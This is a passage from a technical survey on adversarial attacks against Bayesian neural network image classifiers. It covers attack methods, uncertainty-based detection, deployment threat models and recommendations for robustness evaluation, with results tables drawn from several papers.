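For adversarial detection, half of the test set is clean and half is adversarial. If the BNN classifies every clean image correctly and every adversarial image incorrectly, accuracy starts at 50%, and random rejection keeps it there. Accuracy rises to 100% at r = 50 if the detector rejects all the adversarial images first, and falls to 0% if it rejects all the clean images first.

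The paper gives the limits of ASA as 87.5% and 12.5%, on the assumption that accuracy changes in a straight line up to r = 50. It does not, because the number of remaining images shrinks. With a perfect detector the curve is

A(r) = 50 / (100 − r)

up to r = 50, so that rejecting 25% of the images gives an accuracy of 66.7% instead of 75%. Summing the exact curves gives limits of 84.4% and 15.6%. The second figure falls slightly if the BNN also misclassifies a few clean images. The correction affects how one reads the results, since a score of 15.5% is a complete failure and not merely something close to one.

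PGD+ is an attack designed for systems of this kind. Its first 40 steps raise the loss of the averaged prediction, using the label the BNN predicted for the original image, so the attacker never needs the true label. The next 40 steps start from the resulting image and lower the entropy while staying within the original radius. The group found this more effective than using all 80 steps to attack accuracy alone or a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

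The table gives ASA in percent for adversarial detection, for the same networks as above.

| Method | MNIST: PGD | PGD+ | FashionMNIST: PGD | PGD+ | CIFAR-10: PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.16 | 60.16 | 47.73 | 41.30 | – | – |
| Dropout | 24.58 | 27.33 | 31.92 | 28.89 | 22.85 | 19.73 |
| Gaussian variational | 35.28 | 20.28 | 30.68 | 24.92 | 19.78 | 19.89 |
| FSVI | 38.79 | 17.52 | 30.94 | 24.17 | 20.82 | 20.09 |

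PGD causes most of the drop in the scores, although it does not take uncertainty into account. Lowering the probability of the correct class does not necessarily produce a confident error. If the true class has probability 0.01 and the rest is spread evenly over nine other classes, the entropy is 2.2, close to its maximum of 2.3. If a single wrong class has the rest, the entropy is 0.06. The low scores under PGD mean that the attack usually ends near the second case. PGD+ often lowers the score further, but for dropout on MNIST the score is slightly higher than under PGD.

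The paper's summary that all methods fail under attack and come "quite close" to the minimum fits the three approximations that need less computation fairly well, but not HMC on MNIST. HMC kept 60.16% there under PGD+, about ten points better than random rejection and 30% of the way from random to perfect. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored 41.30%, which is worse than random but still well above the other methods.

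A score under one attack is only an upper limit on robustness, so the MNIST result does not establish that better inference makes uncertainty harder to fake, although the paper's discussion notes that HMC was the more robust method on these measures. The group did not need a stronger attack to break the HMC network's accuracy, and they do not report trying one against its uncertainty, with more draws per step or more steps. A score of 60% would also be poor protection in practice. The score is an average over a hundred rejection thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one, and the average is a poor guide to accuracy at that threshold.

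The paper does not test single networks drawn from the posterior, but the same experiment provides indirect evidence about them. The paper reports the mean loss of the averaged prediction on the images that the system keeps. On MNIST under PGD, this loss was 4.1 for HMC and between 7.5 and 10.4 for the three approximations that take less compute. Clean images add little to the mean, so the kept adversarial images must have an average loss at least about that high. A loss of 7.5 means that the averaged probability of the true class is about 0.0006. With ten classes, a network that labels an image correctly must give the true class a probability of at least 0.1, so at most 0.6% of the sampled networks can be right. At HMC's loss of 4.1, the limit is 17%.

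A newly sampled network would almost certainly also fail on a typical image of this kind, so P_safe is close to zero. The invented examples in which averaging succeeds while the sampled models fail, or the reverse, are possible in principle, but these attacks fooled nearly all the networks with the same input.

### Unfamiliar images

Uncertainty can also be used to detect images that belong to none of the classes a network was trained on. To test this with a digit classifier, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of digits and FashionMNIST images. Any prediction the system gives for a clothing image counts as an error, so it does well only if it rejects those images. The attacker changes only the clothing images and tries to lower the entropy of the network's predictions on them, so that the system accepts them as digits. The unfamiliar images were digits for FashionMNIST classifiers and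 house numbers from SVHN for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives ASA in percent.

| Method | MNIST: no attack | PGD | FashionMNIST: no attack | PGD | CIFAR-10: no attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.92 | 47.16 | 77.57 | 45.14 | – | – |
| Dropout | 83.88 | 20.01 | 77.14 | 21.40 | 77.51 | 15.31 |
| Gaussian variational | 83.92 | 18.03 | 75.26 | 16.81 | 79.16 | 15.33 |
| FSVI | 84.10 | 15.45 | 76.75 | 15.15 | 80.54 | 15.24 |

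Measured against the corrected limits of 84.4% and 15.6%, FSVI on MNIST is an almost perfect detector without an attack, but under attack it rejects nearly every digit before any of the clothing images. It was the best of the four methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without an attack, so good uncertainty estimates on ordinary data gave it no protection. HMC again held up best under attack but still did slightly worse than random rejection.

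One-step attacks did less damage. The paper describes FGSM as too weak to turn the accuracy curve downwards, but FGSM still reduced the score to 28.94% for FSVI on FashionMNIST and to below 50% for three other combinations of method and dataset. On CIFAR-10, where the radius is much smaller, the FGSM scores stayed between 73% and 78%.

This test corresponds to the certificates in which Wicker and colleagues put only uncertain outputs in the safe set S. Their certificates for clothing images stopped at a radius below 0.1, and this attack used 0.3, so the results do not conflict. The test has no direct counterpart in P_safe or decision robustness, because a shirt has no correct digit label.

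### Attacks on any posterior expectation

PGD+ is a heuristic for one purpose. Arce and colleagues instead start from a quantity that the attacker wants to control and derive the gradient for it. The quantity can be any expectation under the posterior predictive:

μ(x̃) = E[ g(x̃, y) ]

where y is an outcome drawn from the posterior predictive at x̃, and the attacker chooses the function g. For a classifier, g can return a list with a 1 for the drawn class and 0s elsewhere, so that μ is the list of averaged class probabilities. In one of their regression examples, g is the market value of a wine whose quality a BNN predicts. The attacker picks a target G* and minimises

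J(x̃) = ‖μ(x̃) − G*‖²

over the allowed set. If G* gives every class the same probability, the attack makes the BNN maximally uncertain.

The gradient of J contains a product of two expectations:

∇J = 2 (μ(x̃) − G*) · ∇μ(x̃)

Estimating both factors from the same draws gives a wrong answer on average, because their errors are correlated. Suppose two networks are equally probable, and the target for some quantity is 0. The first network gives the quantity a value of 0 and a slope of 0, and the second gives it a value of 1 and a slope of 2. The mean value is 0.5 and the mean slope is 1, so the true gradient is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. An attacker who uses one draw for both factors gets 0 from the first network and 4 from the second, an average of 2. With a separate draw for each factor, the four possible pairs give 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average to the correct value of 1. The algorithm therefore draws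 two independent samples at every step.

Their other attack is aimed at the whole predictive distribution. The attacker writes down a desired distribution π_A over the outcomes and minimises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the BNN's actual one. The gradient is now an average of ratios:

∇J = −E_{y∼π_A}[ E_w[∇ₓ p(y | x̃, w)] / E_w[p(y | x̃, w)] ]

Independent samples no longer remove the bias, because the reciprocal of an average differs from the average of reciprocals. If two networks give an outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and its reciprocal is 2. With one draw at a time, the reciprocals are 10 and 1.1, which average 5.6. Averaging more draws before taking the reciprocal reduces this bias, but no fixed number of draws eliminates it.

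Arce and colleagues remove it with multilevel Monte Carlo. They start with an estimate from a small number of draws, M₀, and consider the correction from each repeated doubling of that number. Together, the corrections lead to the exact answer. Because there are infinitely many, the algorithm picks one level at random and divides its correction by the probability of picking that level. On average, the result equals the full sum. The algorithm rarely needs large samples. If the probability of picking a level falls by a factor of 2^1.5 with each level, their cost formula gives an average of about 2.2 M₀ draws per estimate.

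The ordinary loss-of-average attack is the special case in which π_A puts all its mass on one wrong class t. The divergence is then −log p(t | x̃, D), the loss of a targeted attack on the posterior decision. The denominator in its gradient is a single positive number shared by all pixels, so it changes the gradient's length but not the sign of any entry. An attack with sign steps, such as PGD, therefore avoids this bias without a special estimator, though a small number of draws can still make the signs noisy. The special estimator becomes important when the target spreads its probability over several classes, or when the step uses the gradient's size. An attack on a system that averages one stored set of networks needs neither sign steps nor the special estimator, because an attacker who knows the set can compute the averages exactly.

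### Entropy raised and lowered on MNIST

Arce and colleagues tested these attacks on a variational BNN they trained on MNIST, using notMNIST images of the letters A to J as unfamiliar inputs. Unlike Feng's group, they attacked in both directions, raising the predictive entropy for digits and lowering it for letters. In a real system, the first attack would make the system refuse valid inputs, and the second would make it accept invalid ones.

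The attack could change each image by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the image, each pixel moves by 0.018, or about five grey levels. By comparison, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 allows changes of Euclidean length up to 8.4. Attacking the digits within the 0.5 limit still made entropy nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but at the same length the attack almost removed the difference between the two groups. When the system kept only its most confident answers on an equal mix of digits and letters, the attack sharply reduced accuracy at every rejection rate.

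The attack on the whole distribution was more effective than the attack on class probabilities for digits, and about as effective for letters. The attacks worked at a strikingly small radius, but the network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, with about 8,000 weights. The classification experiments also include attacks on deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained deterministic networks, but no comparison with a single deterministic network. The experiments are good evidence that an attacker can directly control a BNN's uncertainty, but they do not show whether a larger BNN would be harder to attack or whether a non-Bayesian network would have done worse.

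Most of these results assume a white-box attacker. The few tests of attackers with less knowledge concern regression, and their results differ. In the wine example, the BNN predicted a value of about 1.4 and the attacker wanted 3. An attacker who did not know the architecture did nearly as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with a third of the training data typically ended 0.73 from the target, and one with only the seven least informative of the eleven features ended 1.36 away, little better than no attack. In a simple linear model, an attacker with different training data and a different prior could not raise the predictive uncertainty at any attack strength. Feng and colleagues left the study of attackers without access to the posterior for later research.

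An attacker with access to the training data can also change posterior uncertainty before the system receives any query. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) studies how deleting or copying training examples can raise or lower that uncertainty.

### Newer evaluations and a proposed defence

Research on uncertainty under attack still focuses on deterministic networks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) attributes this to the fact that Bayesian models are unpopular among adversarial training researchers, so robust models with a principled measure of model uncertainty are hard to find.

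Some later comparisons also use much milder attacks. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) tests a BNN, an ensemble, an ordinary convolutional network and a network that predicts sets of classes. Its FGSM attacks on MNIST use radii up to 0.05, a sixth of the customary 0.3. Its PGD attack takes 10 steps of 1/255, so no pixel can change by more than 0.04. The FGSM formula contains a single set of parameters, so it is unclear whether the attack on the BNN used the averaged prediction. High robust accuracy under these settings would not contradict the results at a radius of 0.3.

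If BNNs are not inherently robust, one can try to train them to be. Feng and colleagues object that Adv-BNN and similar methods learn a distribution that no longer approximates the posterior for the original data. They also cite a finding by Bao Gia Doan and colleagues that this kind of training may collapse the posterior onto one cluster of weights, so that the sampled models would make similar predictions.

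Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, answer the first objection by making the attack part of the probability model. They assume that the label of each training image depends on an unseen altered copy x′, drawn from a distribution of possible attacks. The posterior is then

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Πᵢ E_{x′}[ p(yᵢ | x′, w) ]

where x′ runs over attacks on the training image xᵢ. This is a genuine posterior for an explicitly stated model. Ordinary adversarial training follows as the limit in which the attack distribution shrinks to a single worst case and the posterior to a single network. The paper also claims that training against a distribution of attacks can protect against kinds of attack that were absent from training.

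However, averaging over attacks is less strict than taking the worst case. Suppose the distribution contains ten equally likely altered images, and a network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine of them and 0.01 on the tenth. The likelihood for this example is 0.89, a loss of 0.11, but an attacker who submits the tenth image succeeds. A posterior trained this way may well be more robust in practice, but a high likelihood does not imply a high P_safe or a correct decision on every input in T.

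The same paper proposes a second defence for use after deployment. This defence treats the submitted image as a corrupted version of an unknown clean one and averages the predictions over the clean images that could have produced it. The averaging requires the probability that an attack would turn one image into another, which nobody can write down for an iterative attack such as PGD. The simplest version also has to store the whole training set and compare every query with it.

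## Matching the definition to the attacker and the deployment

Feng and colleagues attacked a BNN that based its decisions on an average over 100 weight draws. A BNN can also run as one stored network, draw a new network for every query, or abstain when it is uncertain. The right measure for each system depends on what the attacker knows about the weights in use and whether the attacker must choose the input before the system draws those weights. The table assumes a white-box attacker.

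| System | What the attacker knows, and when they choose the input | Measure of the risk | Attack that estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of many fresh draws | The posterior; before the draws | Decision robustness | Loss-of-average attack, once for each wrong class |
| One fresh draw per query | The posterior; before the draw | Fresh-draw risk ρ, or 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ for N attempts | Attack on the summed margin losses of many draws, checked on new draws |
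| Stored set of networks, averaged | The stored networks; after the draw | Whether that average is right on all of T | Loss-of-average attack with exact gradients |
| One stored sampled model | The stored network; after the draw | P_safe before the draw, that network's own robustness afterwards | Separate attack on each sampled model |
| Average of many fresh draws, with rejection | The posterior and the rejection rule; before the draws | Share of images with an accepted error, and share with a forced refusal | Loss-of-average attack, then steps that lower the uncertainty; for refusals, steps that raise it |

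The margin loss in the second row comes from Carlini and Wagner. It raises ρ by directing the attack towards networks that still classify the input correctly.

If a system averages only a few fresh draws for each prediction, the risk is the highest probability, over inputs in T, that an average of that many draws gives the wrong class.

### When P_safe is the right measure

P_safe is appropriate when the attacker learns which network the system drew. It is also appropriate when a manufacturer plans to ship one sampled model, since anyone who extracts the weights can attack that network. After drawing the network, the manufacturer should test it rather than the posterior, because that network either withstands T or does not. P_safe remains useful if every device gets its own draw. A P_safe of 0.9 then means that about one device in ten has an adversarial input for the given image.

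Keeping the stored network secret helps less when the attacker can try many inputs. If the system stores one of the ten invented networks with separate weak points and doesn't reveal which, a single altered image succeeds one time in ten. But an attacker who sees the system's answers can submit all ten images in turn, and one of them has to work. More generally, an attacker who can try enough inputs succeeds whenever the stored network fails anywhere in T, which has probability 1 − P_safe.

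For the other systems, P_safe is only a diagnostic. A value well below 1 − ρ means the networks have their weak points in different places.

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses sampled models in this diagnostic way to compare priors on a breast cancer dataset. It runs FGSM against each of 100 posterior networks and counts how often the label changes. The label changed most often under a Gaussian prior. With 100 independent draws, the Chernoff bound allows an error of 0.14 in each estimated rate at 95% confidence, and a one-step attack like FGSM misses some adversarial inputs, so only large differences between the priors are informative.

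### Systems that may refuse

Let U be the uncertainty measure and τ the highest uncertainty at which the system still answers. The attacker obtains an accepted error with an input x̃ in T if

ŷ(x̃) ≠ y and U(x̃) ≤ τ

and a forced refusal if U(x̃) > τ. Suppose the road-sign classifier answers only when its averaged probability for some class is at least 0.75. It answers on the original photograph x, where the average is 0.80. It refuses on x′, where the higher probability is 0.57, and on x″, where it is 0.62. With these three images as T, no accepted error is possible, but the attacker can force a refusal with either altered copy. A stricter threshold makes accepted errors harder and refusals easier to force, so an evaluation needs both figures at the threshold in use.

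In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce and colleagues combine the two failures in one figure. They mix digits with clothing images, raise the entropy of the digits and lower that of the clothes, reject the more uncertain half, and measure accuracy on the rest. This is a reasonable way to compare defences, but a deployed system usually has a fixed uncertainty threshold rather than a fixed refusal rate, so an attacker who raises the uncertainty of every image could make it refuse nearly everything.

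### Repeated attempts

If an altered image fools a fresh draw with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". The attacker submits the same image repeatedly and needs to see only the predicted label. The threat is realistic when repeated queries are easy to make and one success is enough, as when someone tries to get a file past a filter.

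Averaging reduces the problem but may not remove it. The exact average classifies the road-sign image x′ correctly, yet a finite average sometimes gets it wrong, and the errors add up over many attempts:

| System, attacked with x′ | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh draw | 33% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Average of 10 fresh draws | 21% | 69% | 99% | over 99% |
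| Average of 100 fresh draws | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 45% |
| Exact average | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lucas and colleagues observed the same effect in randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. When an attacker could try repeatedly, the version that drew new noise for each query was less robust than one that reused the same noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

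They describe this ordering as guaranteed, but for a single image it holds only on average over the choice of fixed noise, because an unlucky choice makes the deterministic version wrong every time. The comparison also assumes that the attacker never changes the image. Changing the image is the better strategy against the hidden stored network above, so fixing the draws protects against an attacker who resubmits the same image but not against one who searches for a changed image that the network misclassifies.

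An attacker can also gain information by repeating a query. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence that returns one of two loss values when a classifier is queried, and explains that choosing between them at random would be unsafe because the attacker could repeat a query until both had appeared. The paper gives the expected number of queries as five when the values are equally likely. If the answers are independent, it should be three, because the first query reveals one value and seeing the other takes two more on average. A BNN that returns the probabilities from a fresh posterior draw for each query leaks information in a similar way, since anyone can average the answers to repeated queries to estimate the posterior predictive.

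### Draws in the attack and in the prediction

An attack on a BNN normally uses one set of draws to construct the altered image, and the system uses another set to classify it. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out what follows from this mismatch. If the scores are roughly linear near the image, the attacker has to move the image by at least

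lead of the true class / (gradient length × cos α)

where the lead and its gradient come from the prediction draws, and α is the angle between the attacker's direction and the direction in which that lead falls fastest. Noise in the attacker's gradient widens the angle, so the image has to move further.

A rough version of the formula shows the size of the effect. Let m be the lead, μ the mean gradient across networks, V the variance of one network's gradient summed over all pixels, and S the number of attack draws. With many pixels and a single step, the required distance is about

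(m / |μ|) · √( 1 + V / (S |μ|²) )

If V is 100 times |μ|², an attacker who uses a single draw must move the image ten times as far as an attacker who knows the mean gradient exactly. With 10 draws the factor is 3.3, and with 100 it is 1.4. The number of prediction draws does not appear in the formula because averaging more networks narrows the angle and shortens the gradient by amounts that cancel.

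The experimental results are mostly consistent with the theory. Accuracy under attack fell as the number of attack draws rose, including under PGD with 100 steps. With 100 attack draws, a variational BNN on FashionMNIST kept 35.8% accuracy when it predicted from one draw and 36.5% when it averaged 100. But for a network of the same architecture whose draws varied more, the same increase in prediction draws raised accuracy from 44.7% to 48.0%, a difference well outside the reported variation. The theory concerns the expected distance to the boundary, while how often a prediction falls on the wrong side also depends on its spread, which shrinks with more draws. In the invented example with a shared weak point, an attack succeeded 65% of the time against an average of 10 draws and almost always against an average of 100.

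Newer work on a different kind of random classifier shows that averaging more runs can either raise or lower accuracy under attack. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, study purification, which passes an image through a random cleaning process before a fixed network classifies it. When one such defence averaged 50 cleaning runs instead of using one, its accuracy fell from 45.7% to 42.8% under their strong attack but rose from 55.5% to 61.6% under a weaker one. Their explanation is that averaging makes the system reliably right on images that most runs get right and reliably wrong on those that most runs get wrong.

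Du and colleagues also identified an evaluation error that overstates an attack's success. Some code checks the altered image after each step with one random prediction and reports success at the first error. If the image fools each new prediction only 5% of the time, the code still has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99 chance of reporting success within 100 steps. That rate applies to an attacker with a hundred attempts, not one who submits a single image. Their remedy is to save the altered images and classify them again with new random draws, which also takes much less computation than repeating the attack.

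Lucas and colleagues recommend also evaluating a version with fixed randomness, so that noise can't mask a weakness. When they attacked a purification defence called DiffPure, the fixed version kept 67% accuracy and the random one 88%. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic part, but their attack may instead have been poorly suited to the randomness. Du and colleagues averaged 20 runs per step, used exact gradients and reduced the accuracy of the same type of defence to about 43%, although the two studies may not have used the same radius.

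### Attacks on large ensembles, and a shortcut

More draws require more computation, and keeping thousands of networks in memory at once may be impossible. In *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020) avoid the memory problem by loading one network at a time and adding its gradient to a running sum. They do not need to store the networks, because they can regenerate each one as needed by rerunning the sampler with the same training data, starting network and random seed.

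This corresponds to the third row of the deployment table, since the attacker has every member of a fixed ensemble. The paper calls the attack "incredibly strong", but only the attacker's knowledge is strong. The formula averages the gradients of the networks' separate losses. Vadera and colleagues equate this average with the gradient of the ensemble's loss, but the two differ for the cross-entropy, as Däubener and Fischer point out, so this is an average-loss attack.

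The attacker can correct this with almost no extra memory by multiplying each network's gradient by the probability that network assigns to the true class before adding it to the running sum. The sum then points in the same direction as the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.

Vadera and colleagues found that the sampled ensembles were much more robust than an ordinary network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and more so as they added networks. Neither result is reliable, because the average loss and the averaged decision can differ more when there are more networks. They also trained a single "student" network to imitate the ensemble, and it was only slightly more robust than an ordinarily trained network. Someone who deploys such a student is deploying an ordinary deterministic classifier and should test it by attacking the student itself, regardless of how the ensemble scored.

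In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) set every weight to its posterior mean and run FGSM on the resulting network, so they don't need to draw networks during the attack. They then test the altered images on the BNN with 50 draws. On MNIST, this attack matched FGSM with five draws and took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. On FashionMNIST, it matched FGSM with seven draws.

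The mean-weight shortcut does not extend to strong attacks. PGD with several draws per step did more damage than PGD on the mean network, which overfitted to that network and transferred less well to the BNN. The shortcut also assumes that the mean weights form a sensible network, which is plausible for a Gaussian posterior around one solution. This assumption can fail with HMC, because averaging two networks that compute the same function but order their hidden units differently can produce a network that computes a different function. The mean-weight attack is useful for quick comparisons during development, but a final evaluation needs a stronger attack.

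### Attackers with less knowledge

An attacker without access to the BNN can construct adversarial examples on another network and hope they transfer. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, tested this on German traffic signs in 43 classes and on satellite images with or without an aircraft. They constructed all the examples on a deterministic convolutional network and gave them to six variational BNNs with the same basic architecture. The table shows accuracy in percent at radius 0.10. MIM is an iterative attack with momentum.

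| Dataset | Attack | Deterministic network | BNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | PGD | 2.4 | 73–79 |
| Traffic signs | MIM | 2.3 | 54–63 |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 28.8 | 53–60 |
| Aircraft | PGD | 1.8 | 21–28 |
| Aircraft | MIM | 1.8 | 20–26 |
| Aircraft | FGSM | 45.4 | 56–63 |

Pang and colleagues label PGD and FGSM "white-box", which is true only for the deterministic network. For the BNNs, every row is a transfer test, and these tests lack a control. A second deterministic network, trained from a different random start, would also resist some of these examples. Without its score, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the Bayesian weights. On traffic signs, the PGD examples also used only about half the permitted radius on average (0.056), while the MIM examples used nearly all of it (0.092). MIM fooled the BNNs more often, although both attacks fooled the deterministic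 network almost every time.

A linear example shows why surviving a transferred attack does not establish white-box robustness. Suppose the BNN's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights of equal size but different signs. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that harms the substitute network. If the two networks agree on the direction for 60% of the pixels, then 60% of the changes lower the BNN's score and 40% raise it, so the score falls by only 20% as much as it would under a direct attack. A direct attack could therefore lower the score by the same amount with a fifth of the radius. High accuracy on transferred examples may mean only that the substitute was a poor match for the BNN, but low accuracy does show that the BNN is vulnerable, because the inputs it misclassifies are real adversarial examples for it.

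In grey-box tests, Arce and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about a BNN that predicts wine quality. An attacker who knew only the seven most informative of the eleven features typically ended 0.43 from the target value, much closer than one who knew only the seven least informative. These tests are weak evidence about image classifiers, since the BNN had a single hidden layer of three neurons and did regression.

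When the goal was instead to shift the whole predictive distribution, the grey-box attacker with the seven best features did slightly better at small radii than the white-box attacker. The white-box search must have missed a better input, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the grey-box attack. The same check works for classifiers. If a transferred or random attack beats the white-box attack, the measured white-box robust accuracy is too high. This happened in the experiments of Carbone and colleagues, where random signs beat PGD.

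### When the defender is unsure about the attacker

So far, the attacker has been fixed and only the weights have been uncertain. The unified framework of Arce and colleagues adds a distribution p(x′ | x, w), which they call the adversarial channel, to describe the defender's beliefs about which altered image x′ an attacker would produce from x. The channel may be a single attack with random noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a separate neural network that learns to generate perturbations.

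Training on more clean images usually narrows the posterior over weights, but it doesn't change the channel the defender specified, because clean images give no information about the attacker. The system also draws its weights from the posterior, whereas a real attacker need not draw anything from the channel and can pick the worst input in T. Decision robustness, P_safe and the fresh-draw risk therefore keep their meaning for a BNN trained in this way, and an evaluation should compute them without using the channel.

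The channel can also be used to define an average-case measure. Suppose that 70% of attackers can only transfer examples and succeed 20% of the time, while 30% have white-box access and succeed 95% of the time. The expected success rate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43. An insurer might want this average, but it gives no assurance against the white-box attackers and changes whenever the mix of attackers changes.

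The practical training algorithm penalizes harmful alterations more heavily than the likelihood that defines the posterior does. To obtain a usable gradient, Arce and colleagues replace the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms. In the earlier example of ten equally likely alterations, one of which fools the network, this raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.47. Because the channel depends on w, each sampled model also trains on attacks against itself. This resembles the game in which the attacker sees the draw, although the finished BNN averages its predictions.

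They tested the method on MNIST with a Euclidean radius of 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if the change is spread evenly. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96 | 6 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87 | 14 |
| One-step attacks with random noise, half the images clean | 96 | 67 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 |
| Learned attack network, half the images clean | 96 | 60 |

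The last row is the best evidence that the defence does not depend on guessing which attack will be used, since that BNN never trained on a standard attack. The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. The baseline also trained on one-step attacks and clean images in equal parts, and its 87% on unaltered digits is poor, so it may have been badly tuned.

Their defence at prediction time averages over the clean images that could have produced the submitted one, and it kept between 77% and 81% accuracy under the same attack. In one version, posterior draws of the weights also count for more if they make the observed alteration more probable. Such figures can be trusted only if the attack takes gradients through the whole defence. On a different type of purification defence, Du and colleagues measured 49.8% accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients and 6.1% with exact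 ones.

### What an evaluation must report

Two robust accuracies for the same BNN can differ because of any of the choices above, so a figure is hard to interpret without them. An evaluation should state:

- **Deployment:** which posterior approximation supplies the networks, whether the system draws them afresh or stores them, how it combines their outputs, and at what threshold it refuses.
- **Draws:** how many the attack uses at each step, how many the system uses for each prediction, and whether the final check uses draws that the attack did not see.
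- **Objective:** the exact loss, including whether the averaging over networks comes before or after the logarithm.
- **Radius:** the norm, the size and the range of the pixel values, preferably with results at several radii.
- **Attacker's knowledge:** whether the attacker has the weights, only the posterior or only a substitute, and how many attempts they get.

A robustness evaluation should report how extensively the attack searched, along with the objective it optimized. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports PGD at 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps for a randomized CIFAR-10 classifier, as well as attacks averaged over the classifier's randomness, a gradient-free attack and a transfer test, which it treats as a complement. Accuracy kept falling as the number of steps grew, which the paper interprets as a sign that the gradients were informative. The decline also suggests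 that 100 steps may not have been enough, so the lowest accuracy reported is still an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy.

The number of test images also limits precision. Du and colleagues ran one attack three times on the same 60 images, with a single prediction draw each time, and measured accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%. Averaging 50 draws narrowed the range to 55–58%. But averaging more draws does not reduce the sampling error from testing on few images. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points for a random sample of 60 images, compared with 0.5 points for 10,000.
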